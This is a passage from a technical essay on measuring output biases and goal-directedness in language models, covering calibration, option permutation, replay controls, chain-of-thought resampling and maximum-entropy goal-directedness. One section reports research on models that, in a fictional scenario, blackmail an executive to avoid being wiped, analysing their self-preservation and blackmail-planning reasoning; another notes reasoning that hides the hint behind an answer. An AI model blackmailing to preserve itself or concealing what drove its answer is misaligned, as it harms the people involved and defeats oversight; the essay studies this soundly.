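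The transformer scores are also strange on their own. A score of 0.34 for Llama means an average entropy of about 7.8 nats, equivalent to a choice among more than 2,000 equally likely tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median of only 1.74 nats for a similar Llama model on web text. Within each transformer's text, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.34. Nearly every token must therefore have scored close to 0 or 1, with about two-thirds close to 0. A model that uncertain about most of its tokens would write mostly gibberish. Blank entries in the recorded probabilities could produce this pattern and also explain why temperature barely affected the transformers, but this is a guess.

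Hryszko proposes a comparison with Zipf's law, under which the *k*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, but doesn't calculate it. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the law gives a score of 0.31, almost the same as the transformers' average on neutral prompts. The match is probably a coincidence, because a model that was falling back on corpus frequencies would score 0.31 at every token, with a standard deviation of zero. Other researchers should reproduce the floor of 0.30 before anyone uses it as a baseline.

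### Random numbers and coin flips

The skew is easier to measure when there are few options and the correct distribution is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent GPT-4o several requests, 200 times each. It chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases.

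The model could describe the distributions much more accurately than it could sample from them. When Jang and colleagues specified a distribution and asked the model for one draw at a time, an average of 52% of the probability would have had to move to other outcomes for the draws to match it. When they asked the model to describe the distribution instead, the figure was 3%.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models favour 42 because it is common in training data. This may be partly right, but Ansari's exact probabilities make it doubtful as a full explanation. For the range 1 to 100, 42 was the top answer in 13 of 33 fine-tuned conditions but only 3 of 16 base-model conditions, where 50 was slightly more popular. If the pretraining corpus were the whole cause, the base models should favour 42 at least as often as the fine-tuned ones.

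Ansari's results also show that the bias against the lowest and highest numbers in a range begins in pretraining, while the bias against multiples of ten appears only after fine-tuning. Base models gave the lowest and highest numbers only 30% to 60% as often as a typical number in between, and fine-tuned models almost never gave them. Base models gave multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, but fine-tuned models almost never did. Fine-tuning also generally lowers the entropy of these answers.

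The prompt's language affects coin flips as well as the choice of numbers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1's coin flips split 54 to 46 in Chinese but were heavily skewed in French and Spanish. An estimate of the skew in one language may therefore not apply in another.

A model's account of its choice cannot replace this kind of test. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases where two models claimed to have answered social-bias questions at random. Depending on the model and the test, 65% to 98% of those answers favoured the same kind of option.

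### Letters, positions and survey scales

Multiple-choice questions add two possible sources of skew. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a preference for a token (such as "A", which is more common in English than "D") from a preference for a position in the list. The token preference follows from the counts in the table above, but the position preference needs another explanation because the same letter can appear anywhere in a list.

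*PageRecall* (2026) gives a small example of the problem. Over 50 questions, a system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly. D was always the last option, so the counts couldn't show whether the system preferred the letter or the position. The developers asked each question again with the answer texts in different slots and took a majority vote. This helps to cancel the preference but can't identify its cause, because D was still always last.

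Changing the order of the answer labels can help separate a model's preference for a letter from its preference for a position. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared lists labelled A to D with lists labelled D to A. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured "A" whether it came first or last. A smaller Qwen model favoured "C" under the usual labels and "D" when D came first, so its preference depended on the combination of letter and position. On easy questions, the models' choices were close to the distribution of correct answers, as we'd expect if they use a default only when the question gives little indication of the answer.

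Models also favor certain answer positions when they write multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and GPT-4o put 46.8% at B, although both were told to spread them evenly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that removing the letters shifted the correct answers towards first place, so the letters can't be the whole cause of the skew.

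Order effects are small in some recent models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), listing an answer first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the effect reached 23.3 points for GPT-5 mini on yes/no questions.

In surveys of language models, the order of the options can affect answers more than the opinion a researcher wants to measure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models answer as liberals or conservatives and put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With persona prompts, the liberal average fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when the researchers reversed the options, and the conservative average fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Both changes are far larger than the original 0.04 gap between the groups. However, averaging over questions can hide political differences that point in opposite directions.

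The order of answer options can affect practical decisions. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the options changed whether a model passed a social-bias test with a preset threshold. But in *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options only changed the summary score from 0.570 to 0.584.

It isn't clear that models copy these habits from people. People answering surveys tend to agree with statements, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. Large training corpora overlap a good deal, so if models were simply copying people, we would expect their leanings to be more alike.

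### From content-free prompts to permutation

Researchers first tried to remove label preferences by calibration. They replaced the question with a content-free input such as "N/A", recorded the probability the model gave each label, and divided the probabilities for real questions by those values. Suppose the model gives A 75% and B 25% for "N/A", and A 60% and B 40% for a real question. The ratios are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, which rescale to 33% and 67%, so the corrected answer is B. Later versions used random words from the task's own texts, or averaged the probabilities over a batch of real questions, because the string "N/A" can itself shift the probabilities towards one label.

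In the previous section's terms, calibration estimates the fixed skew from one or a few histories. It works only if the model has the same default for "N/A" as for real questions.

Calibration also requires the probability of each option. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, notes that commercial services rarely provide these probabilities and concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy when a service returns only text. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias.

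*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) applies a new form of the older idea to models that grade other models' answers and may prefer certain scores. It asks the grader for random integers in the scoring range and uses their average probabilities to estimate that preference. One version puts the grading instructions before the request, because the preference may depend on the task. That seems wise, since a request for a random number may bring out a tendency to choose numbers that look random, which has little to do with grading.

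### Estimating the skew in practice

A researcher can begin with several uninformative prompts in the same language and format as the real task. For open models, the best approach is to compute the probabilities of complete answers directly, before any of the model's own text is in the context. The researcher also needs to check how much probability goes to valid answers. In Ansari's tests, the base version of Mistral 7B looked more uniform than any other model, but only 2.7% of its probability was on a bare number in the requested range.

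Next, the researcher rotates the answer texts through every slot. Each answer then appears equally often under each letter, so a model responding only to content would choose all the letters equally often. If the model chooses one letter more often than the others, it has a preference for that letter or its position. Reordering or renaming the labels separately shows whether the preference is for the letter or the position. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for questionnaires, can automatically reverse the order of the answers and use alternative labels.

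Averaging a model's survey answers over different option orders can remove too much. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that reordering the options pushes the answers towards an even split. If no preference remains after reordering, the model may never have consistently favoured any answer.

When the corpus is open, the researcher can also compare the skew with counts from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that *Infini-gram* finds the longest ending of the history that occurs in the corpus and counts what follows it. For the invented example, it would count the letters after "Answer:". OLMoTrace uses the same kind of index to find passages of an output that appear word for word in the training data, which helps detect copying but doesn't estimate a preference. Long histories often occur only once, leaving a single continuation to count, so the researcher has to shorten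 them. It is better to fix the length before looking at the model's answers, because trying many lengths makes a match more likely.

No prompt is completely uninformative. Random characters look like passwords or corrupted files, and "N/A" looks like an empty cell in a form. The model has learned what tends to follow such text, so its response may differ from its default on a real question. Mamba2's scores varied with the choice of prompt, from 0.535 for nonsense syllables to 0.704 for an empty prompt.

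A match with corpus counts doesn't prove that the corpus caused the skew, because fine-tuning could have produced the same preference, or the agreement could be accidental, as it probably is with Zipf's law. A mismatch doesn't rule out the corpus, because the model may have learned from longer or more abstract patterns than the counts capture. Chance in training also affects the skew. Izzo found that copies of the smallest Pythia model tested, trained on the same data with different random initial weights and data orders, differed more from one another on average than from the corpus counts. A direct test would be to train several models on the original corpus and several on a copy with the counts of the labels A and B swapped. If the label counts cause the preference for A, the models trained on the swapped copy should prefer B.

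## Replaying a model's outputs in other contexts

Neutral prompts and corpus counts give only uncertain estimates of a skew. The shuffled-history control works without an estimate. It replays the model's outputs after other histories, which leaves the fixed skew unchanged, so the skew cancels out of the comparison.

An independent researcher used this control on very small transformers in March and April 2024. He had trained the models to bring about particular outcomes. When he replayed their outputs in other contexts, those outcomes still occurred surprisingly often, which raised the question of how much of the models' apparent influence came from regularities in their data.

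### A sequence that reacts to the model

The models learned a sequence of whole numbers from 0 to 15. To produce the next element, the rule adds one to each of the last 16 elements, multiplies the results together and takes the remainder after division by 17. It then takes the remainder of that number after division by 8, which gives a value from 0 to 7. At odd positions it adds 8, so the sequence alternates between low values (0 to 7) and high values (8 to 15):

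$$s_t = \left[\left(\prod_{i=1}^{16}(s_{t-i}+1) \bmod 17\right) \bmod 8\right] + 8\,(t \bmod 2)$$

For example, if the product leaves a remainder of 14, the next element is 6 at an even position and 14 at an odd one. A random value replaces the calculated one in 2% of cases.

In pretraining, each model saw 20 consecutive elements and learned to predict the next. The researcher trained five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. He then used reinforcement learning, with the models choosing the elements at odd positions. After a model chose a high value, the rule determined the low value that followed, and the researcher reinforced the model's choice if that low value was in a chosen set. The model could affect the low value, and therefore its reward, only because its token was one of the 16 factors in the product.

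The task had three versions. The first rewarded two of the eight low values (0 and 4), the second rewarded four (0, 2, 4 and 6), and the third rewarded six (all except 3 and 7). If all low values were equally likely, the success rates would be 25%, 50% and 75%.

The researcher sampled from the models at temperature one during this training and at temperature zero during evaluation. He also continued a small amount of the original prediction training, because the models otherwise soon lost the ability to predict the sequence. He reinforced successes but didn't penalise failures, since even a tiny penalty made the models worse at everything. All three groups finished well above chance, and larger models did better.

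### The control, step by step

The control compares two distributions of the low value that follows the model's token.

1. Take 200 sequences that each end just before an odd position.
2. Run the model on each sequence and append the token it gives.
3. Apply the rule to each extended sequence. The 200 resulting low values form the *live* distribution.
4. Take the token that the model gave to one sequence and append it to all the sequences. Apply the rule again to get the *replayed* distribution for that token.
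5. Repeat this with the token from every other sequence, and average the results.

The researcher ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the scores.

Suppose there are only two histories, A and B. After A, token 9 leads to a value of 0 and token 12 leads to 3. After B, the effects are reversed. A model that gives 9 after A and 12 after B always gets 0. If we replay either token after both histories, we get 0 half the time and 3 half the time. Each token is as common in the replayed data as in the live data, so the difference comes entirely from which token the model gives after each history.

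An earlier series of blog posts ran much the same experiment on a simple model of a thermostat and a room, breaking the correlation between the thermostat's setting and the room's temperature. One step later, the system's entropy was 1.0 bits with the correlation intact and 2.1 bits with it broken. Breaking the correlation immediately adds uncertainty to the system, so 0.8 bits of that 1.1-bit difference existed before the step, and only 0.3 bits appeared during it. The sequence experiment avoids this complication because its outcome is only the next low value, which doesn't exist until after the swap.

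### Optimisation and impact

The researcher summarised the comparison with two scores. *Optimisation*, or Op, is the entropy of the outcome with replayed outputs minus its entropy with live ones:

$$\mathrm{Op} = \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(F'_a)\big] - H(F)$$

Here $F$ is the live outcome, $F'_a$ is the outcome when token $a$ follows every history, and the average is over the tokens the model gave. Op is 0.69 nats in the example with two histories. It is positive if the model's responses make the outcome more predictable and negative if they make it less predictable. Unlike Yudkowsky's optimisation power, Op doesn't require a ranking of outcomes.

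Op depends only on how spread out the outcomes are, so it can't detect a change from one outcome to another that is equally predictable. *Impact*, or Imp, can. It is the average KL divergence from the live outcomes to the replayed ones:

$$\mathrm{Imp} = \mathbb{E}_a\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F \,\|\, F'_a)\big]$$

The success rates alone give a minimum for impact. Let $s$ be the live success rate and $s'$ the replayed one. For any live distribution $F$ and replayed distribution $F'$ with those rates, the KL divergence splits into three parts:

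$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F\|F') = \left[s\ln\frac{s}{s'} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s'}\right] + s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_+\|F'_+) + (1-s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_-\|F'_-)$$

The part in brackets compares only the rates of success and failure. $F_+$ is the distribution of outcomes among successes, $F_-$ is the distribution among failures, and the primed versions are the same for replayed outcomes. Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound:

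$$\mathrm{Imp} \ge \mathrm{Imp}_{\min} = s\ln\frac{s}{s'} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s'}$$

The bound still holds when Imp averages over many replayed tokens, because the average divergence from several distributions is never smaller than the divergence from their average. A policy reaches the minimum if it raises the probability of every success by one factor and lowers the probability of every failure by another.

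This minimum is very sensitive to how often the replayed tokens succeed. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, it is 0.368 nats if replayed tokens succeed 50% of the time, and 0.072 nats, about 80% lower, if they succeed 75% of the time.

### Telling the models apart by their rewards

The researcher also predicted Op from the success rate. He assumed that replayed outcomes are spread evenly over all $n$ values, so their entropy is $\ln n$. He also assumed that live outcomes are spread evenly among the successes and evenly among the failures. If $p$ is the share of values that count as successes, then

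$$\mathrm{Op} \approx s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

This is the formula for minimum impact with $p$ in place of $s'$.

A model can have far more optimisation than its success rate predicts. On the task with six rewarded values, if the outcome were 2 in 85% of cases and 3 in the other 15%, the success rate would be 85%, which predicts an Op of only 0.03 nats. But the outcome would have an entropy of 0.42 nats, compared with 2.08 nats for an even spread, so the Op would be 1.66 nats. The researcher noted that the sequence rule couldn't produce this exact pattern. A large excess over the prediction suggests that the model is steering towards something narrower than the reward, or something different from it.

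An invented model shows how this can identify a model's reward. It was trained on the task that rewards 0 and 4, and it produces each of them 45% of the time, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other six values. Here is how it scores on all three tasks if replayed outcomes are spread evenly:

| Task | Success rate | Predicted Op (nats) | Measured Op (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewarded values | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
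| Four rewarded values | 93% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Six rewarded values | 97% | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The success rate is lowest on the task the model was trained for, because every outcome that counts as a success on that task also counts as a success on the other two. But the prediction matches the measurement only on the task the model was trained for.

The researcher found this pattern when he evaluated the real models on one another's tasks. Models trained on two values sometimes beat similar-sized models trained on four values at the four-value task. Comparing predicted with measured Op still separated the models trained on each reward from the others. The same test with Imp separated them less clearly, and it left out the models trained on six values because they did too badly for him to calculate a minimum impact.

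This is good evidence that the method can distinguish rewards in a small, known world with a short list of candidate rewards, but little evidence about whether it could discover an unknown goal. Some models had less optimisation than predicted, which shouldn't happen under the formula's assumptions. The researcher attributed this partly to measurement error and partly to the assumption that replayed outcomes are evenly spread.

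He also calculated Op for the sequence generator, with the rule filling the odd positions as in the training data. The score was above zero, even though the rule has no goal, because each element depends on the ones before it and moving it to another history breaks that pattern. Every trained model scored at least as high as the generator. The generator's score is a better baseline than zero for these models, since a model could reach it just by imitating the data.

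### Why replayed tokens succeeded so often

Larger models had more impact, but the minimum impact was lower than the researcher expected. He traced this to a high replayed success rate, which barely changed with model size even though the live success rate rose.

He gave two possible explanations. One is that models of every size learned roughly the same output bias from regularities in the data. His hypothetical example was that 2 might follow 13 more often than it follows 15. The other is that the numbers in the sequence are unevenly distributed.

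The following check, which was not part of the experiment, shows how the two explanations are related. Suppose we replay a token $a$ after many histories. The next low value depends on $(a+1) \times Q$, where $Q$ is the product of the other 15 factors. Every factor is between 1 and 16, and 17 is prime, so $Q$ is never divisible by 17.

Multiplying by a fixed non-zero number modulo 17 only rearranges the remainders from 1 to 16. With token 9, for example, the multiplier is 10, which turns 1 into 10, 2 into 3 and 3 into 13. Reducing modulo 8 then assigns exactly two of the 16 remainders to each low value.

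So if $Q$ is evenly distributed, any fixed token makes all eight low values equally likely and succeeds exactly as often as chance. The same is true of any mixture of replayed tokens, because the choice of token doesn't depend on the history.

An output bias therefore can't explain the high replayed success rate unless the sequence is uneven. It could be, because each element depends on earlier ones and the 15 factors are not independent draws. Unevenness might help most high tokens succeed, or only some that the models had learned to favour. Counting the values of $Q$ in the data would show whether the sequence is uneven, and comparing the success rates of individual tokens would show whether it mattered which tokens the models favoured.

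### Habits that do not depend on the history

The multiplication rule makes this sequence a favourable test for the control. If $Q$ is evenly distributed, a model can do better than chance only by choosing its token based on the history, and the control detects this dependence.

Most tasks aren't like this. If a different rule always produced a rewarded value after token 9, reinforcement would teach the model to output 9 every time, and Op and Imp would both be zero. Like effective empowerment, the control doesn't count a fixed habit as influence, whichever stage of training produced it. The researcher recognised this limitation and suggested other references: a "do nothing" token, random tokens, an untrained model and a model that has had only pretraining.

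A fixed skew also seems to have distorted another part of his experiment, where he used the models' own predictions of the next element instead of the true rule. Op calculated from these predictions was about right for models trained on six rewarded values but too low for the others, especially those trained on two. He suspected the continued prediction training. A model that often brings about 0 and 4 is trained on more of them, and may learn to predict them after any token. It would then predict little difference between live and replayed outputs, so its predictions would understate its influence.

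### Resampling a model's own reasoning

A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought* before its final answer, and each sentence can affect the ones that follow. To measure how much a sentence matters, researchers can cut the chain just before it and have the same model write the rest again. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

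For each sentence, they generated 100 new continuations. Some began with a sentence that meant almost the same as the original and so showed little about its effect. The researchers dropped these and compared the final answers from the rest with the answers when the original sentence stayed:

$$\text{importance} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{answers with the sentence replaced} \,\|\, \text{answers with it kept}\big)$$

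Imp has the live distribution first and this measure has it second, so the two can't be compared directly.

The two methods also differ in their reference policy: the shuffled-history control uses outputs that the model gave to other histories, while resampling uses alternatives that it could have given to the same history. Resampling therefore measures the effect of one draw rather than the model's responsiveness. At temperature zero, the model would write the same sentence every time, so resampling would have no alternatives to compare, although the small transformers had clear optimisation scores at that temperature. Resampling has a similar problem when a reasoning model almost always writes the same plan, because few continuations would omit the plan even if the answer depends on it completely.

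In these mathematics solutions, the most important sentences usually set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Sentences that carried out calculations had less effect. But calculations caused the largest changes under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be a predictable consequence of an earlier plan.

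In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence, the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence wouldn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

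The researchers compared resampling with a technique that prevents the model from using a chosen sentence when it processes later text, and measures how its predictions change. The two methods' estimates of how sentences affect one another had an average rank correlation of 0.20. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, so the methods agree somewhat, but too weakly for one to confirm the other's results for individual sentences.

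### When the model restores what was removed

A model may drop an idea when it rewrites one sentence and then return to it a few sentences later. Resampling would then make the idea look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Thought Branches* by resampling repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the chain of thought. They define an idea's *resilience* as the number of rounds this takes, and they calculate importance using only continuations where the idea never returns.

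They applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant at a fictional company reads emails about a plan to wipe it and about an affair involving the executive in charge. For each of four models, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Ordinary resampling gave roughly equal importance to every type of sentence. With the new method, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

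Selecting chains by their later text can exaggerate a sentence's effect, which makes the result about planning less convincing. A chain that never returns to a blackmail plan will seldom end in blackmail, whatever the removed sentence contributed. The result about self-preservation is harder to explain this way, because the effect was tiny even after the selection. But it comes from a single scenario, and Macar and colleagues caution that a model's internal processing may differ from its written reasoning.

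### Sentences from the wrong context

The same researchers ran a test similar to the shuffled-history control. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's other chains. The model generated the rest at the exact point of insertion, and the researchers selected those with the intended meaning. They count only this last group as on-policy, a stricter use of the term than usual.

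Sentences taken from elsewhere changed the final decision very little, even if the same model had written them. Sentences generated on the spot had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 62.0% of sentences from the model's other chains changed the plan in the nearby text, compared with 67.4% of those generated on the spot. Sentences from other chains had no local effect in 27.6% of cases, compared with 11.4% for those generated on the spot.

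A replayed sentence can be a poor reference in ordinary language because the model may ignore it or quickly correct it, leaving the answer much the same as if the sentence had never been there. This couldn't happen in the 2024 experiment, where the rule multiplied in whatever token it received. But the larger effect of sentences generated on the spot may also come from their content, since they can address the particular emails and plans already in the chain and a general expression of doubt can't. The experiment with those sentences doesn't separate the effect of fitting the context from the effect of being specific.

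Moving a longer passage can work better. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points, they chose a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the chain and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

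The hint's influence can therefore persist in the reasoning after the hint is removed. But the hint may not account for the whole increase, because the chosen chains all ended in the wrong answer. The first part of a chain that reached the same answer without a hint might also lead the model to that answer. Comparing the two kinds of chains would show how much the hint added.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

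Some sentences predict the answer very well but barely affect it. Macar and colleagues studied a model that screened job applicants and found that a sentence saying the answer was no came before a rejection 99% of the time. The sentence hardly changed the chance of rejection, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of possible answers after each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models often went from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the chains of thought by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence that many late steps don't affect the answer. It is weaker evidence about early steps, since a plan can determine the final answer before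 it changes the model's current guess.

Resampling handles early plans better, but generating 100 continuations for every sentence of a long chain takes a lot of compute. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticises it for being less local, because the measured effect passes through all the new text the model writes afterwards. The paper's method estimates how each part of a chain affected the later parts that the model actually wrote. This is useful for explaining one particular chain, while resampling is better for finding out how often the final answer would have been different.

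## Comparing with random tokens and with untrained models

Replayed and resampled outputs come from the trained model, so they have the same fixed skew, which cancels out in the comparison. A researcher who wants to include the skew in the measurement needs a reference that the training data hasn't shaped. One option is to replace the model's output with random tokens, keep everything else the same, and measure the outcome again. The difference between the two outcomes includes the effects of everything the model has learned, even basic grammar and how common the word "the" is. The other option is to replace the model with an untrained copy.

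### Which random tokens

A researcher can draw random tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, or only from the valid answers. The same model can get very different scores depending on this choice.

Take the invented model that gives 7 in 40% of cases and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Let its vocabulary have 100,000 tokens, and let the ten digits, all equally common, make up 2% of its corpus. Because this model always answers with a digit, its KL divergence from a reference $r$ splits into two parts:

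$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, r) = \ln\frac{1}{r(\text{digit})} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, r_{\text{digit}})$$

Here $r(\text{digit})$ is the probability that the reference gives any digit at all, and $r_{\text{digit}}$ is its distribution among the digits.

| Reference | Giving a digit at all (nats) | Favouring 7 (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every token | 9.21 | 0.31 | 9.52 |
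| Draws matched to corpus frequency | 3.91 | 0.31 | 4.22 |
| Equal chance for the ten digits | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

When the random tokens are drawn from the whole vocabulary, 97% of the score comes from answering a request for a digit with a digit. A model with no preference for 7 would score almost as high. Drawing tokens in proportion to their frequency in the training data accounts for how common each token is, but not for the tendency of digits to follow requests for digits.

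Drawing from the valid answers is usually the most informative choice for a multiple-choice question or a number. It requires a list of valid answers, which open-ended text doesn't have. If the model sometimes refuses or answers in words, the divergence is infinite, because the reference never gives those outputs. The researcher then has to report the share of invalid answers separately.

Valid random tokens, drawn from 8 to 15, could also help explain why replayed tokens succeeded surprisingly often in the 2024 sequence experiment. Either the models favoured useful tokens or the sequence itself was uneven. If a model succeeded 90% of the time live, 40% with replayed tokens and 32% with random ones, on a task where an even spread gives 25%, then 50 points would come from matching the token to the history and 8 from favouring certain tokens. The remaining 7 would come from the sequence and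 would be there without any model.

### What a random token does to later text

In that experiment, a fixed rule processed whatever token it received. In ordinary language, a model or a person has to read the random token and continue the text. If a recipe calls for "two tablespoons of" and the next token is a fragment of computer code, everything the model or person writes afterwards is a response to damaged text.

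Liu and colleagues found that models rely more on overall token frequencies when the preceding text is shuffled. A run with random tokens may therefore contain more of the corpus's regularities in its later text than the original run did. This is a problem because the random-token run is meant to be a reference without those regularities.

The effect on outcomes, when measured against random tokens, can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, the assistant's users buy a product 30% of the time when it recommends the product and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recommends the product in every conversation, and only 1% of users who receive gibberish buy it, the gap is 29 percentage points. Four of those points reflect the assistant's ability to write a readable message. A better reference would pick one of five products at random and recommend it in fluent prose, which would give an expected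 purchase rate of 10% and a gap of 20 points. Gibberish is still useful for a cruder test. If purchases are as common after gibberish as after the assistant's replies, the replies aren't raising sales compared with noise.

### Goal-directedness measured from a uniform policy

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, the most developed measure that uses a random reference. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much it helps.

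The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of expected utility that is possible, the researcher finds the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of model policies, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing beyond the goal and a level of competence. The researcher then picks the one that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$ and subtracts the predictive accuracy of a uniform guess:

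$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi'(d \mid s) - \ln\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the decision, $s$ is what the decision-maker observes, $n$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi'$ ranges over the model policies. With several decisions, the terms add up. For a single decision, the model policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

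where $\beta$ sets the competence. At zero the policy is uniform, at high values it nearly always takes the best action, and at negative values it favours the worst.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same. That policy's average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

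Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the score. The score is zero for any outcome that the model's decisions can't influence.

For a single decision, the score is the smallest average KL divergence from uniform behaviour that a policy needs to reach the same expected utility. It is therefore closely related to the measure Garrabrant suggested, with random action as the default.

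Researchers often don't know which utility function to test, so the unknown-utility version uses the highest score across a class of them. For the mouse and the cheese, only three cases matter: wanting cheese, avoiding it and being indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues train a neural network to represent the utility function. Training may not find the highest-scoring function, so the result is a lower bound.

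They tested both versions in Cliff World, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. They first made the optimal policy choose a growing share of its moves at random. Both scores fell towards zero, as they should. They then kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four. The known-utility score fell, because more policies do well on an easy goal and success is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the optimal agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described their behaviour better than the official one.

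The sequence experiment relied on a similar signal, in which more optimisation than the success rate predicts suggests a narrower target. However, Cliff World is a tiny environment. The method also requires running many policies in the environment being studied, so logs of a deployed model's conversations wouldn't be enough.

### When an aimless policy scores

A skewed policy with no aim can have any score from zero to the maximum, depending on the outcome the researcher chooses. For a single decision, the average distance from uniform behaviour splits into a part that the goal explains and a part that it doesn't:

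$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the best-fitting model policy. The table adds two invented mice that always turn left, wherever the cheese is.

| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | Distance from uniform (nats) | MEG for the cheese (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
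| Always moves towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always turns left; cheese equally often on each side | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns left; cheese on the left 90% of the time | 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |

MEG correctly doesn't count a habit of turning left as a desire for cheese when the cheese is equally often on each side, but it scores the same habit as a moderately strong desire when the cheese is usually on the left. A shuffled-history control would give both mice zero, because their moves don't depend on what they see. If the researcher measures where the mouse ends up instead of whether it eats, both mice score the full 0.69.

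A similar problem arises with language models. The invented digit model scores 0.31 nats for the goal of outputting 7, whether it copied the preference from its corpus or acquired it in fine-tuning. Richer outputs make the problem worse, because any deterministic policy has the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very informative. The measure makes more sense for outcomes that follow the text, such as a user's purchase. Even then, a regularity from the corpus can happen to lead to the outcome, as the habit of turning left leads to the cheese.

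### Testing a measure on an untrained model

An untrained model can take the same prompts as the trained one and differs from it only in lacking what training put into the weights. Comparing the two is a good test of the measure itself, because it can reveal high scores that come from the structure of the input text or from the architecture, which a comparison with random tokens wouldn't.

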